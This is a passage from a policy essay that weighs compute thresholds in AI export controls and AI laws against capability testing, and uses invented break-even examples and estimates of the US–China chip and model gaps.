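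Transformer argues that a compute cutoff is more practical than testing every new model, which would make start-ups pay for expensive evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Under a cutoff, only a handful of large companies would pay. If tests found nothing alarming in one generation of models, officials could raise the cutoff to the level of the next generation.

Some invented numbers show what the second stage can and cannot fix. Suppose developers release 1,010 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. A compute filter selects 9 of the dangerous models and 50 of the harmless ones. The tests then flag 90% of the selected models that are dangerous and 10% of those that are harmless.

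| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 10 | 1,000 |
| Selected by compute | 9 | 50 |
| Restricted after testing | about 8 | 5 |

Testing clears 45 of the 50 harmless models that the filter caught. But nobody tests the dangerous model that the filter missed, so better tests can't find it. Officials should therefore set the filter well below the compute at which they expect danger, since a false positive leads only to a test. An export cutoff that leads straight to a refusal has to be much higher to avoid blocking harmless models, and then it misses more dangerous ones.

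Efficiency gains still shrink the margin. Even if efficiency only triples each year, a filter set ten times too low in January 2025 would have almost no margin left now. Transformer proposed raising the cutoff slowly, assuming that new dangers appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but GPT-5 and most of the Claude models of 2026 have made it much less safe.

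### What the EU and American states do

The European Union comes closest to the two-stage design. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

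A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that a model above the cutoff poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below it. The Act lists other criteria for adding a model, including the quality of the training data, test results, the number of registered users and whether at least 10,000 businesses use the model. These criteria form a composite index without weights, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. It can also amend the 10^25 figure. Heim and Koessler think the Act's wording implies that the figure should follow the frontier, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

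California combines compute with company size. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a company-wide safety framework and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. According to Anthropic's later figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are below the threshold. The advantage of attaching duties to the developer is that Anthropic must still meet them if it has trained even one model above the threshold. The state's technology department must review the definition by 1 January 2027.

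New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, adds a cost test to the compute threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that it covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, as well as models distilled from them. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and they cite research finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that has continued, the cost test will exclude models below roughly 3 × 10^26 operations by the time the act takes effect. The compute cutoff therefore rises automatically as computing gets cheaper, although legislators may not have intended that.

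The advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks in August 2026. Congress has considered several federal bills but passed none. The state laws mostly lack a strong second stage. A company above the cutoff has to describe its safety practices, but according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no American law requires those practices to be adequate to the risks.

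Federal officials have apparently judged some finished models without a public, fixed cutoff. ARI says in its August document that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Developers can't train a model to stay just below a secret threshold, but they also can't plan around it, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently.

A Treasury Department rule on investment in Chinese AI companies resembles an export control and uses compute cutoffs. Since January 2025, it has required investors to report certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^23 operations. It prohibits some deals above 10^25, or above 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The rule applies the heavier restriction at higher compute levels, as Heim and Koessler recommend, but it still uses compute to help decide which deals to prohibit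 and doesn't then require a test of the model.

### The numbers in proposed treaties

Proposals for international agreements differ much more than these laws do. *How to Catch a GPU*, the July 2026 survey, includes four that give numbers. They come from Al Ramiah and others, who describe a "pause button" for AI; Scher and others, who want to prevent superintelligence from arriving too early; Miotti and others; and Anthony Aguirre.

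| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above | Ban above | Hardware monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and others | 10^22 | 10^24 | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and others | none given | 10^25 | none given |
| Miotti and others | 10^25 | 10^27 | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | about 1,000 H100s |

The compute limit in the strictest ban is a thousandth of the limit in the loosest. A limit of 10^24 would have outlawed Falcon 180B, from 2023, while a limit of 10^27 would permit GPT-6 Astra. The gap is partly due to different aims, since a group that wants to halt progress will choose a lower number than one that wants to license it. But all four proposals are meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, and their authors had access to the same research. If that research showed how much compute it takes for the danger to begin, their limits would be closer together.

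### Chips before training, models after it

Officials can't test a chip for dangerous abilities the way they could test a model. When a company applies to ship 10,000 H100s, nobody has trained the models that will run on them, so officials can't rank those models, score them in an index or send them to a laboratory. The buyer may not have decided what to build, and the same chips could train a translation system one year and a hacking model the next. Officials have only the buyer's word about how it will use them.

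Export officials can establish who the buyer is and how much computing power it will have, because the speed of each chip is on its datasheet and the quantity is on the invoice. This is the main reason capacity limits remain in export controls while the arguments for a training cutoff look so weak. A capacity limit also restricts inference and experiments, which a training cutoff does not cover.

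It is hard to check compliance abroad at the scale BIS has chosen. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 H100s the equipment looks like that of a supermarket or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. This evidence comes from a single analysis, in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the November cutoff, at about 758 H100s, is well below the size this method can detect.

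BIS must therefore rely on exporters and data-centre operators to count the chips and identify the customers. It must do so even for American chips already built into foreign equipment, which the rule also covers, according to Morrison Foerster. A higher limit would be easier to check from outside, but it would let companies that BIS wants to restrict get more computing power.

Finished models are different because an American developer that wants to send a closed model's weights abroad has the model on its own computers, where American officials can reach it. Officials could test whether the model helps with biological weapons or hacking, the dangers that BIS named in January 2025, and give it the tools and inference budget that a capable attacker would have. Nobody can recall weights once they have left, so it would be reasonable to make the developer wait for the result.

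The 10^26 control relied on compute alone, so it could have blocked a harmless model above the cutoff and let a dangerous one below it leave without a licence. A rule that also tested models could correct both errors if its compute filter were low enough to include smaller models. Officials might also want to examine a model below the filter if its developer or an outside researcher reported a dangerous ability, as the European Commission can.

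Compute would still be useful when officials cannot test a model, for example when they set security requirements before a training run abroad. They may also lack access to a closed model that a foreign company trains on American chips, though they would then depend on the company for the compute figure too.

Better methods will make the 12,000,000 TPP limit less effective too, and Morrison Foerster describes no timetable for changing it like the one for the 2025 chip caps. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the firm suggests that companies use them to question the number and the way BIS adds up linked data centres.

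## Is it too early to set a cutoff, or too risky to wait?

BIS also invited comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Federal Register (2025) records 67 of them. One came from Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, who wrote it within a day or so of publication and posted the text on the technology forum Hacker News. Kanan called the regulation premature, because there were "too many unknowns in future AI development" for a fixed compute threshold to be a reliable sign of risk. The argument has three premises:

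1. Nobody can foresee what methods developers will use to build future AI systems.
2. So no fixed amount of training compute will reliably indicate risk.
3. The government should not yet impose a rule that rests on an unreliable indicator.

Kanan supported the first two by arguing that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute needed for training, that progress was unlikely to stay tied to transformers, and that companies were shifting computation from training to inference, which the rule did not address. Much of this has held up, although nearly all language models are still transformers.

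The second premise does not follow from the first. A cutoff could be reliable for a year or two, just as a weather forecast is useful for a few days even though nobody can foresee next month's weather. The argument holds only if methods will change enough to matter while the rule is in force. That turned out to be true for a cutoff of 10^26 set in January 2025.

Kanan had accused BIS of assuming that scaling up a model automatically makes it dangerous, but some replies on Hacker News questioned whether the agency needed that assumption. One user read the cutoff as a claim that a model *below* it can't be all that dangerous. A harmless large model would disprove the assumption Kanan described but not this claim, which would take a dangerous small model to disprove. An agency relies on the user's claim when it decides which exports to leave alone, and efficiency gains weaken that claim more,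 because they let models below the cutoff do what once took more compute. The user conceded that the idea might still be flawed for Kanan's reasons.

Another user thought the cutoff did not need to indicate risk. The United States controls only the latest night-vision goggles, since anyone can buy the older kinds. If a model takes little compute to train, other countries could train one themselves, so exporting it would not give them a new capability. This is a good defence of a cutoff meant to protect a lead, but it holds only if other countries know the efficient method. A model that takes little compute to train can still be hard to copy. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below the cutoff, yet the best open model trailed its models by four to seven months on British hacking tests.

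### The perfect and the good

A user called tivert challenged Kanan's central argument, saying it let "the perfect be the enemy of the good", and compared it to leaving a barn door open because a better door might come along. Another user replied that there was no barn door to close. A third called a cap on operations a decent start, since the government could update it.

Most of this dispute is about the third premise. People who agree with Kanan that a fixed number goes out of date can still want the rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose estimate of algorithmic progress is among the highest published, told BIS in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that officials should allow for such progress when they write and update export rules. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the government to keep and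 strengthen the rule.

The third premise is too strong as a general principle. Whether to act on an unreliable indicator depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on what would happen without the indicator. People install smoke alarms that go off mostly for burnt toast, for example, because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm.

But tivert takes for granted that the rule, though imperfect, does more good than harm. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's country tiers as an admission that enforcement has practical limits. BIS wanted to reduce the number of surplus chips that might eventually reach China, without trying to police every sale. A serious objection would therefore have to show that the rule's harms outweigh the benefit of the delay, not just that some chips would get through.

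The word "yet" also makes the third premise a claim about timing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, reports the same claim from critics of AI regulation generally, who want governments to postpone rules until regulators know more. The paper responds with the Rio Declaration, a 1992 environmental agreement under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. This principle contradicts Kanan's third premise where damage would be irreversible, but it covers only cost-effective measures, and the two sides disagree about whether a measure is cost-effective.

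### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this problem in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, a government can still change how it develops but doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

BIS faced both the risk of acting too early and the risk of waiting too long when it set its cutoff at 10^26 operations. The cutoff excluded models already in circulation and relied on a forecast about the next generation. If BIS had waited for proof that models above 10^26 were dangerous, those models might well have spread too.

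Collingridge's dilemma doesn't favour acting early over acting late. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still perform tolerably despite mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work.

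The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would have been easier to reverse than its chip quotas. If the government had withdrawn the control, developers could have started exporting weights the next day. The quotas would have influenced where companies built data centres costing billions of dollars, and those buildings would have stayed where they were after a repeal.

The law itself proved easy to undo. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it was rescinding it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a law firm's note, records. (MIRI's comment on how to improve the rule is dated the following day.)

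Updating a rule is harder than dropping it. When the point came up on Hacker News that the cutoff could be updated, one user cited the federal minimum wage, which Congress can raise at any time but had left at $7.25 an hour since 2009. The user proposed multiplying the cutoff by 1.5 every year. Another user, tivert, asked why anyone would automatically relax a rule meant to keep an adversary behind. The notification level for computer exports in the 1990s was also slow to change. A cutoff that expires unless BIS renews it would be easier to correct than one that stays in force until someone changes it.

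### What is waiting worth?

Economists have a more exact way to decide when to wait. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the chance to learn more before an irreversible decision has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with the example of a government that can preserve a forest or clear it for farming, but doesn't yet know how valuable the forest is. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, preserving it throughout is worth 320, and preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. If it turns out to be ordinary, the figures are 60 and 140. If both outcomes are equally likely, a government that commits today to preserving the forest forever gets 190 on average. One that preserves it for now and decides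 after learning its value gets 230. Clearing the forest today would remove that choice, because the government could not bring the forest back.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses the same result for investments. Waiting has this value when the investment is irreversible, its returns are uncertain, and time will resolve the uncertainty. The OECD adds that waiting gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

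Setting an export cutoff and waiting to set one can both have irreversible effects. If BIS waits, a developer may send a dangerous model's weights abroad, and nobody can recall them. If BIS acts, foreign buyers may turn to Chinese chips, and the factories built to meet that demand will remain even if BIS repeals the rule. The OECD describes the same difficulty with global warming, where a government can waste money it will never recover by acting too soon or allow permanent damage by acting too late. Option value therefore supports Kanan only if acting would cause more irreversible harm than waiting.

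Where the information comes from also matters. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of regulation, distinguishes learning by waiting, where facts about a technology emerge with time, from learning by doing, where they emerge only when someone scales it up. Learning by doing risks scaling up something dangerous that nobody can scale back down, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

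Most of the knowledge BIS lacked in January 2025 was of the second kind. Nobody could find out what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do until somebody trained one. The weight control did not stop American companies from training such models at home, so it would not have slowed this kind of learning much. It might even have helped, because BIS would have learned from licence applications how much compute a model took, which outsiders can often only estimate. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal would have collected such figures with little paperwork. A reporting threshold is therefore an easy way to address the complaint that too little is known, and that complaint counts mainly against rules that restrict exports based on training compute alone.

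### A break-even example

A calculation with invented numbers can show which assumptions the dispute depends on. The one real figure, used only as a loose guide, comes from Just Security, a law and policy journal, which puts Chinese models about seven months behind American frontier models on average since 2023 and attributes the gap partly to compute. Suppose that a cutoff delays a rival's access to dangerous abilities by three months for each year it is in force, but only if it still tracks risk, and otherwise causes no delay. Suppose also that each month of delay is worth $2 billion to the country imposing the cutoff, and that the rule costs $3 billion a year in lost sales, paperwork and strained relations with allies.

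net benefit per year = p × d × v − c

Here p is the chance that the cutoff still tracks risk, d is the months of delay, v is the value of a month and c is the yearly cost. With c = 3, d = 3 and v = 2, the rule breaks even when p = c / (d × v) = 50%. On these numbers, a cutoff with a 60% chance of tracking risk is worth having, even though most people would not call it a reliable indicator.

The break-even chance changes a lot with the other assumptions. The yearly cost stays at $3 billion in this table:

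| Value of a month's delay | 1 month gained | 3 months gained | 6 months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | never worth it | 100% | 50% |
| $2 billion | never worth it | 50% | 25% |
| $4 billion | 75% | 25% | 12.5% |
| $10 billion | 30% | 10% | 5% |

Two people who agree on how well compute tracks risk could still disagree about the rule if one values a month at $1 billion and the other at $10 billion.

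Reliability also falls with time. Suppose the chance starts at 80% and falls each year to 70% of the previous year's level, while the delay, value and cost keep their original values.

| Year | Chance that the cutoff tracks risk | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | +$1.8 billion |
| Second | 56% | +$0.4 billion |
| Third | 39% | −$0.6 billion |

This rule is worth having for two years and should then be repealed or given a new cutoff. Even if Kanan is entirely right that no fixed number will stay reliable, rejecting the rule at the start would have been a mistake. But defenders would be wrong to keep it unchanged into the third year just because it had once been worth having.

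None of this yet counts the option to wait. Suppose now that the chance is 60% and that after a year officials will know for certain whether the cutoff works, whether or not they have imposed it. If they have imposed it and it fails, they repeal it. If they have waited, they impose it only if it works. These are the expected net benefits over two years, in billions of dollars:

| Assumption | Act now | Wait a year |
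|---|---|---|
| Repeal leaves no lasting cost | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Imposing the rule strengthens a rival permanently, at a cost of 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The same, with an even chance that the ability spreads beyond recall during the wait | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the first row, acting is better by $0.6 billion, which is the first year's expected gain. Waiting has no advantage because officials can drop a bad rule as easily as they can decline to adopt one. In the second row, a government that acts pays the permanent cost for certain, while one that waits pays it only if the cutoff works, which makes waiting better. In the third row, the ability can also spread irreversibly during the wait. If it does, there is nothing left to control in the second year, so acting is slightly better again.

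The margins are small, and different inputs would change the ranking. Still, by this estimate, how easily a cutoff can be repealed matters about as much as how accurate it is, and neither Kanan's comment nor most of the replies covered what would remain after a repeal.

### Falling costs and a limited window

The value of a month of delay changes over time. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models what happens after a frontier developer demonstrates a dangerous ability. Other actors compare the value of having it with the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the ability worth acquiring. The gap between the number who want it and the number a government will tolerate keeps widening, even if the government's policy stays the same.

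Controls make an ability harder or more expensive to acquire. On Hacker News, one user thought the control on model weights was pointless because foreign intelligence agencies would simply steal them. Another replied that the aim was to make theft difficult, since few defences prevent anything outright. Sytsma's model partly supports both views. In the model, the added difficulty or expense changes the decision of actors for whom the ability is only just worth acquiring, but not that of a large state that would pay almost anything for it.

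The length of the delay follows from simple arithmetic. If a control multiplies the cost by k, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, an actor near the margin gets the ability later by:

delay in years = log k / log g

If costs fall threefold a year, a control that triples the cost gains one year, and even one that multiplies it by ten gains only about two. If costs fall tenfold a year, the first control gains less than six months and the second about one year.

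Enforcement capacity is also limited. Suppose an agency has to watch 10 actors today, the number triples every year, and the agency has enough staff to watch 90. It will reach its limit in two years, and tripling its budget would gain one more year. Sytsma therefore recommends methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Having a few chipmakers and cloud companies screen their customers might qualify, but sending an inspector to every buyer would not.

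In Sytsma's model, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, so a government could avoid failure by preventing either of the two that policy can influence. But Sytsma expects export controls to buy time and does not count on them for permanent containment. Sytsma wants governments to use that time to put safeguards on whatever else an attacker needs to turn an AI ability into harm. For a biological weapon, that would include materials and a laboratory, which may remain scarce after capable models have become common.

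This affects the break-even example, because the value of a month's delay depends on how people use it. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it to companies so they could fix flaws in their software that attackers might otherwise have found first. Without those repairs, the delay would have been worth much less.

Sytsma calls the framework stylised. It shows whether costs favour acting sooner or later, but a government would need its own estimates to work out how many months it has. The framework also reveals a difficulty in Kanan's argument, because the efficiency gains that make a fixed cutoff unreliable also reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities, which shortens the time in which any control can help. Uncertainty about these gains therefore counts against waiting as well as against choosing a number.

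### Does it depend on how soon superintelligence arrives?

In the Hacker News thread, a user called casebash attributed the whole disagreement to different forecasts of AI progress, writing that most of the objections made sense only if AI would not become extremely powerful in the near term. People who expect slow progress can insist on strong evidence before regulating, but a rule like this one looks too weak to those who expect malicious actors to get dangerous technologies through AI within a few years.

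Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's National Security Adviser, and Tal Feldman made the same point about chips in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. They asked whether AI progress would accelerate towards superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks) or level off for a long time. They argued that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals would struggle to copy it quickly, so the United States should tighten controls along the whole chip supply chain.

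Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) agrees that the answer depends on the forecast but makes the opposite forecast. If the United States could reach superintelligence first by delaying China for a few years, it might gain a permanent advantage, and blocking sales of the best chips might make sense. But the commentary found that scaling had stopped producing major gains and that leading models had become commodities, which customers told apart by price and ease of use. In that case, controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs, without gaining the United States a decisive advantage.

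The forecast has not held up well. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the trend on hacking tests. A policy that assumed AI had plateaued would have needed revision by the spring. The conditional part of the argument is unaffected, since anyone who still thinks superintelligence is far away has reason to value each month of delay less. But delay would still have some value, because large-scale hacking and surveillance do harm even with AI well short of superintelligence, and both grow with the number of chips.

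Sullivan and Feldman's case for tight controls also needs an extra premise, that superintelligence is hard to copy. If a rival could catch up within seven months, as Chinese developers have on average, being first would bring a lasting advantage only if the leader could do something irreversible in that time.

Timelines also affect the downsides of controls in the example. A chip industry takes many years to build. If the critical period is the next two years, factories that open in eight hardly matter, and the permanent harm from strengthening a rival is small. Over 20 years, that harm could outweigh everything else, and no cutoff chosen today would still track risk at the end. Short timelines therefore make controls look both more beneficial and less harmful. But rapid progress in algorithms would also make a training cutoff go out of date sooner. Someone who expects superintelligence very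 soon therefore has a strong reason to want controls, but a weak reason to want a training cutoff unless officials revise it every few months.

### When is an imperfect cutoff worse than none?

The example assumed that a cutoff that no longer tracks risk brings no benefit and costs only its running expenses. But such a cutoff could also do harm, because officials who think models below it are safe may stop looking at them, and companies may relax their own checks. If this false assurance does $2 billion of harm a year whenever the cutoff has stopped tracking risk, the break-even chance rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the rule with a 60% chance is no longer worth having.

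BIS acknowledged that models trained with less than 10^26 operations already had worrying abilities, but people who know the cutoff without having read that explanation could still assume that models below it are safe. Officials could reduce this risk by regularly testing a few models below the cutoff and publishing the results.

A cutoff can also draw attention away from better policies. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, argues that compute thresholds and limits on releasing model weights have narrowed the policy debate. Neither keeps personal data out of AI systems used for surveillance and choosing targets. A government that has passed a compute rule may think it has dealt with military AI and fail to regulate the data.

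The evidence is mixed on whether an early cutoff prevents a better measure from being adopted. The 10^26 figure passed from the Biden executive order to the export rule and then into state laws, although nobody had shown that any ability appears at that level. A number already in one law is easy to put into the next. On the other hand, when BIS repealed the weight control, it did not replace it with a test of dangerous abilities. If the cutoff had been preventing a better measure, one might have expected that measure to appear in the 18 months after BIS stopped defending the rule. Kanan did propose rules for particular high-risk uses instead, but, as tivert also pointed out, these are difficult for an exporter to apply to a general model.

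The remaining failure, losing customers abroad, is the hardest to reverse. Several of the replies to Kanan warned that buyers in neutral countries who could not get enough Nvidia chips would turn to Huawei, since a mediocre chip is better than none, and that their money would help Huawei improve faster. A comment published by the Cato Institute made a related argument about models. It said that American developers need customers around the world because those customers generate data for research, and that any limit on the spread of American models therefore weakens the country's lead.

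A case from 2026 shows how quickly competitors can exploit a restriction. Lawfare, which covers national security law, reports that the United States applied export controls to an AI model itself for the first time that year. The developer could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the affected models for everyone. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that companies in any country could download and run. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from China's Alibaba, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk.

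Lawfare treats all three announcements as deliberate responses. But training a model takes time, so the control did not create these competitors; it gave them a selling point. Whether they kept the customers would depend on how good the models were and how long the restriction lasted. Customers can switch back to an American model in an afternoon, whereas a country that has spent ten years building chip factories will probably keep using them.

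Even for chips, only the growth in Chinese production that the controls cause should count as a cost of the controls. One Hacker News commenter who defended the rule expected China to catch up eventually, but thought it worthwhile to make this slower and more expensive because the money would otherwise go to ships and missiles. China was also developing its own chips for reasons that a repeal would not remove. Brookings reports that when the United States agreed to license H200 sales, China approved some imports but attached conditions and limits designed to continue its push for self-reliance. If Chinese factories would have been built anyway, the permanent cost in the example is well below $2 billion. If it is under $1.5 billion, acting now is better than waiting, even without the risk that the ability spreads.

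## What have imperfect chip controls achieved so far?

The delay and cost in that example were invented, but researchers have estimated some of the real figures. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, yet their models are usually only four to nine months behind. Smuggled and rented chips replace much of the computing power that the controls block. It is much harder to estimate how much of either gap the controls caused.

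### The gap in computing power

Chinese and American chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents. They usually divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This ignores memory and software. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the measure probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform.

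One of China's largest AI data centres is a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the computers inside can draw, then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably there. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

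At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days, and Colossus 2 in less than three days. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations would take Horinger most of a year and Colossus 2 about three and a half weeks.

National totals are less certain. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and foreign clouds. The Chinese figure included 1.9 million projected deliveries of weaker chips, mainly the H20, that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, so the real Chinese total was probably lower. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had 74.4% of the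 world's AI computing power in early 2025 and that countries other than China had 11.5%. That leaves about 14% for China, roughly a fifth of the US share.

The gap in new supply is even wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would add less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, that figure would reach only 6%.

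Export controls affect both halves of that calculation. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC does for Nvidia. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

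Some claims overstate the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's figures, a 13-fold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output, so a hundredfold increase would fall short only if Nvidia's output grew more than sevenfold from 2026 to 2027.

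### The gap in models

Since 2023, Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capability index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time has come from the United States.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two measures of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The backward-looking measure is how long ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking measure is a forecast of how long Chinese models will take to reach today's American level. The forecast matters more to a government that wants to know how long a rival will take to gain a new ability.

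| Comparison | Chinese or open-model lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Best open-weight models against closed ones, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Forecast time to match Claude Mythos Preview | 6.6 to 12.5 months |

The second row comes from Epoch AI and the last three from scaling01. The two rows for Kimi K3 differ because Artificial Analysis gives most of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which the model is unusually good at. In the last row, the central forecasts for Moonshot and Z.ai both fall in late December 2026, nearly nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also put the possible lag at up to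 nine months in late November.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which looks more dramatic. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, from Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. These percentages are a poor guide to how far behind Chinese models are in time. A model that scores 94 on a test where the leader scores 97 is about 3% behind, but it makes twice as many mistakes.

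Comparisons of released models may also understate the lead. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models that summer, partly because the legal status of models with dangerous abilities was uncertain.

### Why the model gap is narrower

Suppose that two countries use equally good methods at any given date, but one puts R times as much compute into its largest training run. The earlier formula for delay applies here with one addition, h, the yearly growth of the largest runs in both countries. As before, g is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability:

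lag in years = log R / log (g × h)

| Compute advantage of the leader | Slow progress (g = 3, h = 2) | Fast progress (g = 10, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 7 months |
| 25 times | 22 months | 10 months |

A large gap in compute therefore produces a modest lag in time, which is shorter when the field moves faster. But the lags in the table are longer than most of the measured ones. Z.ai's GLM-5 took about a fifteenth of 10^26 operations to pre-train. If the leading American models of early 2026 took about 10^26 and Z.ai's methods were equally good, GLM-5 would have been 8 to 18 months behind them. British testers found its successor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind on hacking, though Z.ai hasn't said how much further training that model had.

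This is partly because R for a single training run can be much smaller than the national ratio. CSIS argues that China needs only one laboratory with enough chips in one place, and that China could probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips. Followers also have an easier job because they can see which methods worked. Some use distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has several times traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories, but outsiders don't know how much these attempts helped, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasize them.

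The chip gap can still matter when the model gap is narrow. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but they did not on Epoch AI's index. Its main argument was that a country's total compute would still matter after the models drew level.

Chinese developers complain of a compute shortage. ChinaTalk reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's chief executive had repeatedly called the company compute-constrained. In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* described Chinese technology leaders tempering expectations that they would soon overtake the United States. These statements are fairly good evidence because they go against the speakers' interests by giving Washington a reason to keep the controls. A Huawei executive said instead that domestic chip companies had largely overcome the American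 curbs, according to Geopolitechs, but Huawei has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the chips that would replace Nvidia's.

### How many chips get through?

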